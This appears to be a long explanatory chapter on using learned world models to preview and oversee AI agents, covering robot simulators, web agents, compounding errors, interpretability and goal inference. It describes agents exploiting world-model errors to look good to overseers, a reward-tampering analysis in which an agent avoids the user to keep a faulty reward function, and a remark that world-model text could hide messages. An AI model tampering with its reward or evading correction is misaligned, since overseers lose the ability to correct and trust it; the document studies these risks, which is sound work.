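Previews can also help before a robot is released. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see as it moved. They ran eight versions of a robot policy inside this simulator on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether the robot succeeded in each eight-second video. The team compared the results with trials on real robots, and the whole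 project included more than 1,600 such trials.

The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the real ones. The team also used an image editor to add toys, unfamiliar objects or a coloured cloth to the scenes. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success the most. Its videos suggested a possible reason, as they showed a policy that was told to put a pink brush in a bowl reaching for a more familiar banana.

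For safety tests, the team simulated scenes that would be risky to stage. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so even though a pair of scissors was lying on it. Both behaviours recurred when the team rebuilt the scenes with props. These are examples, and the team gives no figures for false alarms or for dangers that the simulator missed. The team also shows a video in which an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else.

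This test has an advantage over watching a Dreamer policy inside its own world model. The Gemini policies learned from human demonstrations on real robots, so they had no chance to adapt to Veo's mistakes during training. Some of that advantage would disappear if developers used the simulator's scores to choose or train the next policy.

### Simulating the next click

A web agent can buy the wrong ticket or delete a file with one click. WebDreamer, the system in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), asks a language model to list possible actions and simulate the result of each. A language model then scores each simulated outcome several times as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent takes the action with the highest average score. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) adds a judge that explains what is wrong with a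 poor simulated outcome, so the agent can propose a better action before it clicks.

Early language models were bad at the prediction step. In *Web Agents with World Models* (2024), models were given two similar pages and had to pick the one that an action would lead to. They were right 54.75 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models have improved greatly since then, but the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes that WebDreamer's results got worse as it looked further ahead.

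WebDreamer's scores measure progress on the task, so a harmful click can score well. *SafePred* (2026) instead uses predictions to look for risks, including delayed ones, in the actions of agents that operate a computer. It improved safety with both large and small language models as the predictor. Its failures came from weak reasoning and gaps in the written safety policy.

Newer evidence is less encouraging. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) gave predictions increasing influence over agents' decisions and found that safety did not steadily improve. Letting predictions constrain the agent sometimes gave useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments. The constraints could also reduce the number of completed tasks, and they cost much more to run. This fits Song and Cai's finding that an ordinary predictor can make language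 agents worse.

### Errors that grow

All these methods depend on an accurate preview, and the simplest threat to accuracy is a long rollout. Each prediction in a rollout builds on the previous one, so a small early error affects all the later predictions. Suppose that at each step, the kitchen robot's model enlarges the existing error by 10 percent and adds another 2 millimetres. The predicted position of the hand would be off by about 3 centimetres after 10 steps and 33 centimetres after 30. The rollout might then show the arm passing safely behind the cat when the arm would actually hit the cat.

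Replanning after every action limits the damage from prediction errors, but an overseer who approves a whole plan in advance doesn't get this correction, and one who reviews each step may not see where the plan is leading. Most current systems use short previews, such as eight seconds in the Veo simulator and one step in many web agents. Rahtz and colleagues kept much longer rollouts coherent by training their dynamics model on its errors several steps ahead, though only in a single small arena.

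Accuracy also depends on which actions the overseer asks about. As He and colleagues found with MuZero, errors grow as actions become less typical of the agent's own policy. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a simulated car's world model on data with no right turns, its safety filter wrongly classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. That error was cautious, but *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a more dangerous case, in which a world model predicts that an unfamiliar situation is safe and the filter lets the robot enter it.

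### Model exploitation

Such errors matter more because plans don't run into them only by chance. Planners and policies search for high scores, and one way to get a high score is to find a place where the world model is wrong in the agent's favour.

Suppose every plan is worth exactly 0, and the model's errors in valuing them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner compares 10 plans, the best-looking one will have a predicted value of about 1.5 on average. If it compares 1,000, that average rises to about 3.2, though the chosen plan is still worth 0. An overseer who sees only the chosen plan therefore sees the one the model overestimates most, and the preview becomes more misleading as the planner searches more plans.

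In a 2018 experiment with the video game Doom, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on 10,000 games of random play, then trained a controller entirely inside the model's "dream". The player had to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters and survive for up to 2,100 time steps. In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the dream's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

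They added noise to address this problem. The world model outputs probabilities for what happens next, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how randomly it samples from them. The table gives average survival times for controllers trained at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the dream | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
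| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the world model's dream never fired, so the controller learned nothing about dodging. An overseer who relied on the dream would have picked the controller that did worst in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the dream was harder and less predictable than the game, so tricks stopped working reliably and the controller had to learn to dodge. Raising the temperature further made the dream too hard to learn from.

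Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by trying the controllers in the real game. Such tests are easy to run in Doom, but previews are supposed to reduce the need for them. They also note that their controller could read the world model's hidden state, which gave it more ways to manipulate the dream than an ordinary player has. Dreamer's actor also reads its world model's latent state.

ReQueST uses the same search to help the overseer, who reviews the clips with the highest predicted reward and can catch many of the reward model's mistakes before the agent acts on them. But the overseer judges only what the clip shows. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts that a dropped mug will bounce, the overseer may label the drop as harmless. That label is correct for the clip, but it teaches the reward model that dropping a real mug is harmless.

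### What the preview leaves out

A rollout can be accurate in everything it contains and still omit the harm, like the MuZero-style model that had no vase. Safety filters inherit this problem because they read the latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) warns that proving something safe in the latent space does not automatically make it safe in the real system. It compares three ways of giving a filter the information it needs:

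- Engineers can freeze the world model and train a classifier on its latent state. This leaves the predictor untouched, but the classifier can't recover anything that the latent state has lost.
- They can add safety labels to the world model's own training loss, as SafeDreamer does with its cost. The latent state then has a reason to keep track of known dangers, although the model's objective now includes the designers' view of what is dangerous.
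- They can train a second encoder on the safety labels alone and place it beside the unchanged world model.

None of these helps with a danger that nobody labelled. A model that reconstructs the whole image is more likely to keep information about such a danger, which is a reason to prefer a world model like Dreamer's for oversight, even where one like MuZero's plans better.

An accurate, complete video also may not show what the agent bases its decisions on. MuZero and V-JEPA 2-AC plan with latent states and never generate pictures, so an engineer who wants pictures has to train a separate decoder. That decoder might draw a plausible mug even if the mug has no effect on the planner's calculations. Dreamer's policy chooses actions without using forecasts, and some language agents can call a simulator and then ignore the result.

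Rahtz and colleagues' version of ReQueST avoids most of this gap. Its dynamics model predicts video frames, the reward model scores those same frames, and the planner uses the scores to pick actions. The person watching a clip therefore sees the reward model's input, though not which details affect the score. Engineers can test whether the display is faithful in other systems by altering a prediction, for instance by adding a cat to the robot's path, and checking whether the action changes. If the action stays the same, the display is a poor guide to the agent's reasons.

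### Remedies and their limits

The usual defence against unfamiliar situations is an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately on the same data. They tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce. A planner can then subtract a penalty for disagreement:

adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

Suppose the robot's models predict a reward of 10 for a new shortcut, with a disagreement of 4, and a reward of 7 for its usual route, with a disagreement of 0.5. With λ at 1, the adjusted rewards are 6 and 6.5, so the robot takes the usual route. The 2025 work on uncertainty-aware filters applies the same idea to safety, using a filter that steers the robot away from situations where the world model is uncertain.

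The evidence for such penalties is mixed. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works, discusses two methods for learning from fixed recordings. MOPO penalises rewards where its model is uncertain, to limit exploitation of the model's errors. The COMBO paper, however, reports settings in which uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to harm performance. The survey adds that a model can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about the plans a planner selects.

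Penalties also discourage good new behavior. The overseer might want the robot to try an unusually careful route, but the models' predictions may differ as much for that route as for a reckless one. An ensemble also can't detect an error that all its members share. Every model trained on the driving logs in the braking example would overestimate the danger of braking, and their matching predictions would make the wrong answer look reliable.

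Fresh observations can reveal shared errors. People who play inside a world model, as they did with Dreamer 4, may notice results that look absurd. A running system can also compare each prediction with what happens next. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Domberg and Schildbach used such mismatches to detect unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. The warning comes after the prediction has failed, so it helps only if the system still has time to recover.

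### Evidence from real use

In their survey, Wang and colleagues sort safety evidence into four levels: whether predictions are accurate, whether planners use them to choose well, whether the agent then behaves safely, and whether the whole system remains safe through monitoring, faults and software updates. They find plenty of work on predictions and plans, some on the behaviour of physical robots, and little on sustained operation. Most studies test only one detector, one switch to a backup controller or one release.

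None of the evaluation resources the survey examines measures the whole chain: accuracy of the internal state, correct ranking of alternatives, timely intervention, physical harm, and recovery after a bad update. So although experiments give good evidence that previews can prevent accidents, there is little evidence about how often they would do so over years of use in homes or on roads. Attackers add to this uncertainty, because someone who can tamper with a predictor's training data or inputs may be able to make a harmful plan look safe.

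The survey recommends a test that would address exploitation directly. Researchers would take a fixed set of plans from the same starting point and evaluate each one twice, in the learned model and in an independent simulator or a controlled physical test. They would then calculate the *selection regret*:

U(best plan) − U(plan the model chose)

where U is the value according to the independent test. If the best plan for moving the mug is worth 10 and the model's favourite is worth 4, the regret is 6, however convincing the favourite looked in the preview. Researchers would also count the dangerous plans that the model marked as safe. A good result would still cover only the plans in the set, and Wang and colleagues note that perfect ranking is no help if the agent never proposes a safe one.

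## Is a world model easier to interpret than a policy?

A preview shows an overseer only what they think to check. If researchers could read a world model directly, they might discover that it leaves out vases without having to simulate a broken one. A world model might also be easier to read than a policy, which can be a disorganized set of habits, because a world model has to resemble something people already know about.

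### Ruthenis's argument

The most ambitious version of this idea is in Thane Ruthenis's *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), which argues that if people could fully understand and edit an advanced AI's world model, they could align the AI even if its plans and values stayed opaque.

There are two main reasons to think a world model would be readable. The first is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that good concepts summarise real regularities in the world, so different minds tend to arrive at the same ones. For example, an AI that deals with forests should form something like the concept of a tree. The second is that many parts of an AI need to look things up in its world model, which creates pressure to store concepts there in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could then read the whole model. Ruthenis sees no such pressure on an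 AI's habits and goals, which people might have to decipher one by one.

People could then search the model for a concept they want the AI to care about, such as following instructions as intended. They could retrain the AI to pursue it, or keep only the world model and train a new policy on top. Discarding the old policy would also remove any goals it had learned, but this requires a world model that can be cleanly separated from the policy. In an agent like Dreamer 4, much of the policy's skill is stored in the world model's weights.

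Ruthenis concedes that the language models of the time didn't seem to have one unified world model. When researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its answers about the tower reflected the change, but its answers about Rome didn't mention the tower. Ruthenis expects more capable systems to be better integrated because they have to combine facts from different areas. For instance, an AI that argues with someone while playing chess against them can learn about their mood from their moves.

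In the post, Ruthenis cites a theorem that an AI performing its task optimally must keep all the information that affects its decisions. It can drop the rest, so a self-driving car need not represent planes overhead. This suggests a limit to what we can learn by reading a world model, since even a perfectly readable one could leave out the vase.

### The replies

Commenters on the post questioned how much the natural abstraction hypothesis would help. One pointed out that the same world can be divided up in many ways, and that training affects which division an AI learns. For example, people can be grouped by profession or by ethnicity, and neither grouping can be recovered from the other. Another commenter noted that the hypothesis helps only with concepts that are natural, faithfully learned by the AI and understandable to people. A third was optimistic about finding the concept of a chair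 in a world model but pessimistic about finding human values.

The most important objection here is that "ontology is not the whole of action". Two robots could have identical models of the kitchen, even if one put mugs in the dishwasher and the other smashed them. Both models would contain the concept of a broken mug without revealing which robot was trying to break mugs. Ruthenis replied that people would supply the goals themselves, using concepts they found in the world model, and that the plan was never to read goals off it.

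That answers the objection for someone building a new agent, but not for an overseer who wants to know what an existing agent is trying to do.

### Pictures from MuZero

MuZero is a hard test of whether world models are readable, because its training loss does not reward a recognisable representation of the world. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained it on Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car's true state is two numbers, position and velocity, and MuZero's latent state had four. When they plotted the latent states for a grid covering the full range of positions and velocities, much of the grid was still visible, though bent and stretched. MuZero had also rearranged the grid by value, so two states with similar positions and velocities could be far apart in the latent space if the car needed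 many steps to get from one to the other.

They also found that, for the same sequence of events, the states MuZero encoded from real observations and the states it predicted lay in different regions of the latent space. A researcher who had learned to read the encoded states could easily misread the predicted ones, which MuZero uses to plan.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder that turns latent states into pictures. For the Atari games, they also added a loss that pulls imagined states towards encoded ones. The decoder worked well on familiar positions in 9×9 Go and Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row, but its pictures were blurry after 20 imagined moves. In Atari, it drew most outlines correctly but had trouble with small moving objects. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, it couldn't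 draw the ball.

The Breakout agent still averaged about 359 points, which would be hard without tracking the ball. So an object missing from the picture may still be represented in the latent state. The good pictures also don't prove that an ordinary MuZero represents the same things, because the reconstruction loss trained the latent state along with the decoder. When Guei and colleagues reduced the weight on that loss from 25 to 15 or less, the Breakout pictures were mostly wrong.

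The added training did little harm to performance. Agents with a decoder were slightly stronger at both board games, better at Ms. Pac-Man, and slightly worse at Breakout and Pong. This is more encouraging than Hu and Xu's result, in which an extra prediction loss lowered the agent's success rate.

Guei and colleagues used the decoder to inspect a Gomoku search tree. Legal positions were clear, while impossible ones, such as those reached by placing a stone on an occupied point, were blurred. An overseer might use the blur as a rough sign that the planner has reached unfamiliar positions. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still correctly favoured Black.

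Even clear pictures of MuZero's imagined positions would not fully explain its moves. MuZero averages the values of many imagined positions, so no single picture accounts for a move. In Go, its overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out, so it can choose well even when many of those positions are wrong.

### Probes and what they miss

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a fact, such as a ball's position, from a network's internal numbers while the network stays fixed. Researchers often report its accuracy as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

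Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two Atari world models: IRIS, which is a transformer, and DIAMOND, which generates images by removing noise. In Breakout, linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, and its vertical position with an R² of 0.58 and 0.57. A probe on the raw pixels scored −1.31 for horizontal position, so both models had made the ball easier to find. The probes were almost perfect on the paddle and the score, but so were probes on raw pixels, so this result is much less informative.

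A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. To test whether IRIS uses what the probes found, Zhang pushed its internal state along the directions they had identified, and its predictions changed more as the push got stronger. This is weak evidence that IRIS uses the information, because a strong enough push in almost any direction is likely to disturb a network. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

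There is a deeper problem, which is that a probe reads one moment, while a world model is supposed to predict the next. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define a *faithful* world model by two conditions. Write r(s) for the latent state that the encoder assigns to a true state s, f for the true dynamics and f̂ for the learned dynamics. Then

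f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

for every state and action, so imagining an action and then looking at the result gives the same latent state as taking the action and then encoding what happened. The second condition is that no two true states share a latent state. The ten-state ring model meets the first condition perfectly, since it always predicts the robot's position correctly. It fails the second, because it gives the same latent state to an intact vase and a broken one.

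To test the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared imagined latent states with encoded ones. The table shows the R² between them, as a percentage, after ten imagined steps on a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright. LeWM is a JEPA trained without rewards. For the last column, the researchers added the true velocities to the images.

| World model | Trained on true states | Trained on images | Images plus velocities |
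|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2 | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4 | 29.6 | 80.8 |
| LeWM | 100.0 | 96.7 | 99.6 |

Task performance is a poor guide to whether a world model describes the world accurately. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could earn high rewards even when their imagined states were badly wrong. LeWM's imagined states were much more accurate, but it earned only 151 points from images, compared with 757 from true states, because its rollouts stayed accurate for less time than it takes to swing the pole up.

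Probes would have missed much of this. Across three simple tasks, they usually recovered positions with 0 to 7 percent of the error of a probe trained on shuffled answers. Velocities were harder to recover, at 3 to 22 percent. In a separate demonstration, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner perfect knowledge of the current state and added noise to its predictions. The probes still recovered the current state perfectly, but the rollouts and rewards got worse. An overseer who probed such a model could read off the cat's current position but would not learn that the model's predictions of the cat's movement were wrong.

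They tested only three small environments without randomness, and they present their results as counterexamples, not as a verdict on all latent world models.

Similar questions arise for larger video models. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) attributes V-JEPA 2's opacity directly to its lack of a decoder. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) uses linear probes to look for motion and intuitive physics in the encoders of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2, which learns by reconstructing missing pixels. A simple probe is useful here because a powerful one might compute the physics itself, even if the encoder doesn't represent it.

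### Reading policies directly

Policies can contain readable knowledge too. AlphaZero's network outputs only move probabilities and a value, while the rules of the game supply the world model. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from that network. Researchers have also recovered the board from a transformer trained only to predict moves in Othello, and have found planning circuits in model-free agents. But none of these studies probed both the world model and the policy of one agent to compare which was easier to read.

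The policy may even contain predictive information that the world model lacks. Some agents succeed despite poor latent dynamics, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest, as one explanation, that the agents' policy and value networks may hold predictive information that makes up for the errors. Someone who examined only the world model would then miss this information.

A readable predictor also doesn't have to be separate from the policy. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) trained a navigation policy to predict future latent states. The agent collided in 18.05 percent of episodes without any prediction, 22.00 percent when the prediction targets came from a separate vision model, and 13.45 percent when they came from the policy's own representation. Decoders could still recover free space, depth and object layout from a single predicted state.

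These results support a weaker claim than Ruthenis's. A world model has an advantage because researchers can check its predictions against events, and they have nothing equivalent for checking a policy's motives.

### The smallest model is hard to read

Some world models may be unreadable for mathematical reasons. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, consider a tester who wants to build a simulated world for an AI agent. All that the agent can ever detect is the probability of each sequence of outcomes, given each sequence of actions:

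p(y₀, …, yₜ | a₀, …, aₜ)

Many different world models produce exactly the same probabilities, so the tester can choose among them. Merging states that behave identically saves memory. Some models can shrink further, but only by giving up ordinary probabilities.

Suppose the kitchen has a cabinet with two compartments. The robot can put a mug in either, but opening one door empties both compartments, so it can check only one. The table shows the probability of finding a mug.

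| Contents | Opens left door | Opens right door |
|---|---|---|
| No mugs | 0 | 0 |
| Left mug only | 1 | 0 |
| Right mug only | 0 | 1 |
| Both mugs | 1 | 1 |

No two rows are the same, so an ordinary model needs all four states. But the last row equals the second plus the third minus the first. A model could drop the "both mugs" state, represent it as one part "left mug only", one part "right mug only" and *minus* one part "no mugs", and still make every prediction correctly. But a probability of −1 has no meaning, so nobody could sample a possible situation from this model or follow how one unfolds step by step.

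Rosas and colleagues show that a tester who allows such *quasi-probabilities* can always remove this kind of redundancy, which is not always possible with ordinary probabilities. The most compact model can therefore be impossible for a person to interpret.

For interpretability, they recommend a model that groups histories into a single state when they have the same implications for the future, whatever the agent does next. In the cabinet example, this model has four states, one more than the smallest model. They prove that it is the smallest model an agent could keep up to date from its own experience, and that it is unique. This gives researchers a specific structure to look for inside a good predictor, and earlier work has found related structures in transformers.

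An investigator might also want to run a model backwards, from a broken mug to the moment when the accident became likely. Rosas and colleagues show that this reversal is exact only if the previous state depends on just the next state and the action between them. If other actions matter too, the investigator can still calculate probabilities for how things began, but the reversed model may not reproduce the original behaviour.

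Their theorems concern exact models that a tester builds, and they don't show that training drives neural networks towards quasi-probabilities. Similar codes are still possible, because latent states can contain negative numbers. But designers can exclude negative numbers. *LpWM* (2026), a project involving LeCun, trains a JEPA whose latent states are nonnegative and mostly zeros. Planning then succeeded with simpler predictors that had failed on ordinary latent states, and the results suggest that such states are also easier to interpret.

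### When a model splits into modules

Even a readable world model may be too large to read all at once. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) work out when a large world model is made up of several smaller, connected ones.

Their test asks whether a group of variables has its own self-contained memory. Take the group's present memory and all the inputs it will receive. If the rest of the past adds nothing to predictions of what the group will do, the group can be a module. In symbols, this quantity must be zero at every time step:

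I(group's future ; past | present memory, future inputs)

Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The procedure finds the smallest group that passes, checks that the remaining variables can run without the removed memory, and repeats on them.

Boyd and colleagues illustrate this with a solar-powered Mars rover. The camera image depends on the motor commands only through the rover's position, so navigation can be separated first. Battery and temperature form a single module because the heater drains the battery and the cold makes it less efficient. The rover's commands don't affect the weather, so the weather forms another module. An engineer could then check the weather model without understanding navigation.

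Modules also make it easy to see what a simplified model leaves out. If the day is sunny and the rover's reward depends only on its position, a designer can delete the weather, battery and temperature modules without changing the predictions about navigation. But deleting them would hide an overheating battery from an overseer, much as the ring model hid the vase.

The theory applies only when a module's outputs do not affect its later inputs. This is a serious restriction, because real agents constantly look at the result of one action before choosing the next. The test also needs probabilities over long histories, which are often impractical to compute, and it can give more than one valid division. Boyd and colleagues illustrate the method with the rover but have not yet tried it on a trained world model.

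### World models written as programs

Instead of deciphering a neural network, engineers can have a language model write the world model as code. The vase might then appear as a single rule:

`if robot.position == 4: vase.broken = True`

An overseer can read this rule, test it and correct it. The overseer can also spot omissions, since a program with no variable for the vase can't predict what happens to it.

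WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis introduced in 2024, uses a language model to write a Python program that must reproduce everything the agent has seen so far. The program must also be optimistic, meaning it allows some plan to succeed, which leads the agent to explore. When a prediction fails, the language model revises the code. This works well in grid puzzles such as Sokoban, where a few exact rules cover every case and the agent can learn them from little experience.

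PoE-World (Piriyakulkij et al., 2025) replaces the single program with many short ones, each describing one regularity, such as how a ball bounces. It multiplies their predictions, giving more weight to the programs that fit the data best. The combined model can represent randomness, and the method modeled the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from brief demonstrations. Each program is easy to read, but a prediction can depend on the weights of many programs.

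Lehrach and colleagues applied the approach to board and card games in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025). A language model turned written rules and example games into code, and a tree search used the code to choose moves. The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves directly, in nine of ten games. As in AlphaZero, the search can treat its model as the rules of the game, but here a person can also read the code and check it for mistakes.

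Language models write far better code now, but these systems also depended on receiving a convenient description of the world, such as a list of objects and their positions. A kitchen robot receives camera images, so a neural network has to produce the list, and that network might leave out the vase before the program runs. Some things are also hard to put into short rules, such as how a cloth folds or where a cat will go next.

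A world model could also be too large for people to read. In the discussion of Ruthenis's post, one commenter proposed building an AI's world model from ordinary language, equations and code. Someone replied that a successful one might grow to terabytes of interconnected text, and that its wording could drift from human usage or hide messages. In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis has since proposed a standalone world model, but an overseer would learn little more from code that nobody has time to read than from a neural network.

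## Finding and changing the goal

Two robots can share a perfect model of the kitchen and still have opposite goals, so advocates of separation hope to find the difference in the parts of the system outside the world model and correct it there.

### What behaviour can't reveal

An overseer might first try to work out the robot's goal through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that this cannot succeed without assumptions about how the agent makes decisions. The paper is about human preferences, but its argument applies to any agent.

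They describe an agent by its reward function R and a rule p that turns reward functions into policies. They call p a planner, though it need not search or even be sensible. The overseer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Here are three robots that put every mug in the rack:

| Robot | Reward for racking a mug | Reward for smashing it | Rule for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | −1 | Take the action with the highest reward |
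| Anti-rational | −1 | 1 | Take the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Rack the mug, whatever the rewards are |

The anti-rational robot's reward function favours broken mugs, but the robot always chooses the action that earns the least reward. These two reversals cancel in every possible kitchen, so no further observation can tell it from the rational robot. For any policy and any reward function, some rule turns that reward function into that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. The possible loss is also large, because whatever a helper does to serve an unknown reward function, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

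Preferring the simplest explanation may favour the wrong one, although this is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair of rule and reward. Adding two minus signs takes hardly any code, so the anti-rational robot is about as simple as the rational one. The indifferent robot is close to the simplest possible, because its description is little more than the policy itself. The formal results assume a programming language in which operations like negation are short. A realistic description of a person probably needs much more code, because it would have to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number shifts the price that someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

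If engineers wrote the robot's search and know its rule is to pick the plan with the highest predicted reward, they can exclude the anti-rational and indifferent robots. Knowing only the environment doesn't help, since the theorem holds even for an observer who knows it perfectly.

Some ambiguity remains, because the robot might value the rack, a clear table or the patch of floor in front of the dishwasher. Armstrong and Mindermann note that observers can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching an optimal agent in a wide enough range of environments. A callable world model could make that cheaper. Engineers could give the planner an imagined kitchen with the rack in a different place and see where it sends the mug. After all such tests, they still couldn't tell R from 2R or R + 5, but these lead to the same choices. (The scale matters again if someone adds a separate penalty for hitting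 the cat.)

All this requires an agent that actually chooses by the known rule. A model-predictive controller does, but Dreamer's policy is a trained network, and training it to maximise imagined reward doesn't guarantee that its actions will. Even when the search is known, engineers have to know whether it minimises or maximises. LeCun's planner minimises a cost, while MuZero maximises a reward, and anyone who confused the two would read every preference backwards.

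### Three places to look

Engineers who built the agent can inspect its reward model instead of inferring its goal from behaviour. But a separated agent's value function and policy prior can also hold information about its goal. The value function reflects past rewards and policies, and the policy prior favours actions that worked well in training.

The value function can easily outweigh the reward model. Suppose a robot expects a reward of 1 at every step, uses a discount factor γ of 0.99, and looks five steps ahead. Its total discounted reward is 100, of which the five imagined rewards contribute 4.9 and the value function contributes 95.1. An engineer who replaced the reward model but left the value function alone would have changed the source of only about 5 percent of the score.

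The prior can outweigh both when the search is short. Suppose MuZero is choosing between action A, with a search value of 0.5 and a prior of 95 percent, and action B, with a search value of 0.6 and a prior of 5 percent. The table applies MuZero's selection rule with the constants that He and colleagues list, holding the search values fixed for simplicity.

| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B |
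|---|---|---|
| 50 (the Atari budget) | 45 | 5 |
| 800 (the board-game budget) | 333 | 467 |

If MuZero samples its move in proportion to visits, it picks A 90 percent of the time after the short search and B 58 percent of the time after the long one. B overtakes A after about 525 simulations. The prior's bonus for an action shrinks as visits accumulate, so a longer search relies more on the values. He and colleagues cite a result that describes the visit counts as an approximate balance between high value and staying close to the prior.

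An overseer who read only the reward model and value function would predict B in both cases. B would need a lead of about 0.31 instead of 0.1 to get even half the visits in 50 simulations. A prior left over from an old goal can therefore preserve the old behaviour after engineers have corrected everything else, particularly on a robot that has little time to plan.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

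A separate reward function still allows some things that a single trained policy does not, including a defence against *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent has a reason to do this.

Suppose the kitchen robot can spend an hour racking ten mugs, for 10 points, or spend it rewriting its reward program to pay 1,000 points for nothing. A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive:

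Σₜ R(sₜ; θₜ)

where θₜ stands for the reward function in force at time t. Rewriting the program changes θ, so that plan is worth 1,000 and wins. The alternative, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber, is *current-reward optimisation*. At time k, the agent predicts the future states and scores all of them with the reward function it has now:

Σₜ R(sₜ; θₖ)

By this measure, the rewriting plan is worth 0 because it puts no mugs in the rack. The agent may correctly predict that it would receive 1,000 points, but that prediction no longer counts in favour of the plan.

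This calculation needs a world model that predicts states and a reward function that applies to them. A reward model trained on whatever reward the agent receives, as in MuZero and Dreamer, could make the result wrong. After one successful act of tampering, the reward model would learn to predict 1,000 points for tampering.

A further complication is that the robot's future self will act on whatever reward function it has by then. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that take this into account from agents that ignore it. Their example is a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects this mistake if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the reward function by stepping on certain tiles.

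| Agent | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| Standard | Changes the reward function to pay for both, then collects both |
| Current-reward, planning for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current-reward, ignoring later changes | Leaves the tiles alone, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The second agent has an incentive to keep its faulty reward function, so it protects the function from the person trying to fix it. The third agent plans as if it would choose all its future actions using its present reward function, so it has no reason to prevent or seek a correction. But it also won't protect its reward function from accidents.

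Everitt and colleagues derive these results for ideal agents from causal diagrams. Experiments are needed to show whether trained agents behave this way. The guarantee for the third agent also assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the world. This assumption would fail if, for example, other agents inspected the robot's reward function before deciding whether to cooperate with it. Separation may also not be necessary, since Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, a model-free method, may ignore later changes naturally.

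Current-reward optimisation also doesn't improve a bad reward function or stop the robot from feeding false information to a good one. A robot could tape a picture of a tidy kitchen over its camera without changing its reward function. Everitt and colleagues propose scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations, since a robot that remembers taping up the picture should still believe that the table is dirty. But the goal then depends on the world model's internal representation, which causes problems later.

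### One model, many rewards

Separation should also let engineers change the goal while keeping the world model. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* with Plan2Explore, an agent built on Dreamer.

In the first phase, the agent explores without any task. Five small networks predict the encoding of the next image, and their disagreement is the reward. The agent trains a policy in imagination to find situations where the networks will disagree, goes there, and adds what it sees to the world model's training data. Disagreement is a better guide than prediction error because five well-trained networks will agree on the average outcome of a coin toss even though none can predict the toss.

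In the second phase, the researchers supply a reward function. The agent uses it to label its old recordings, trains a reward model on the labels, and trains a new policy and value function inside the existing world model. It needs no further contact with the environment. Across 20 simulated control tasks learned from images alone, the agent nearly matched a Dreamer agent that had received the task's rewards throughout, and it did better at making a one-legged robot hop.

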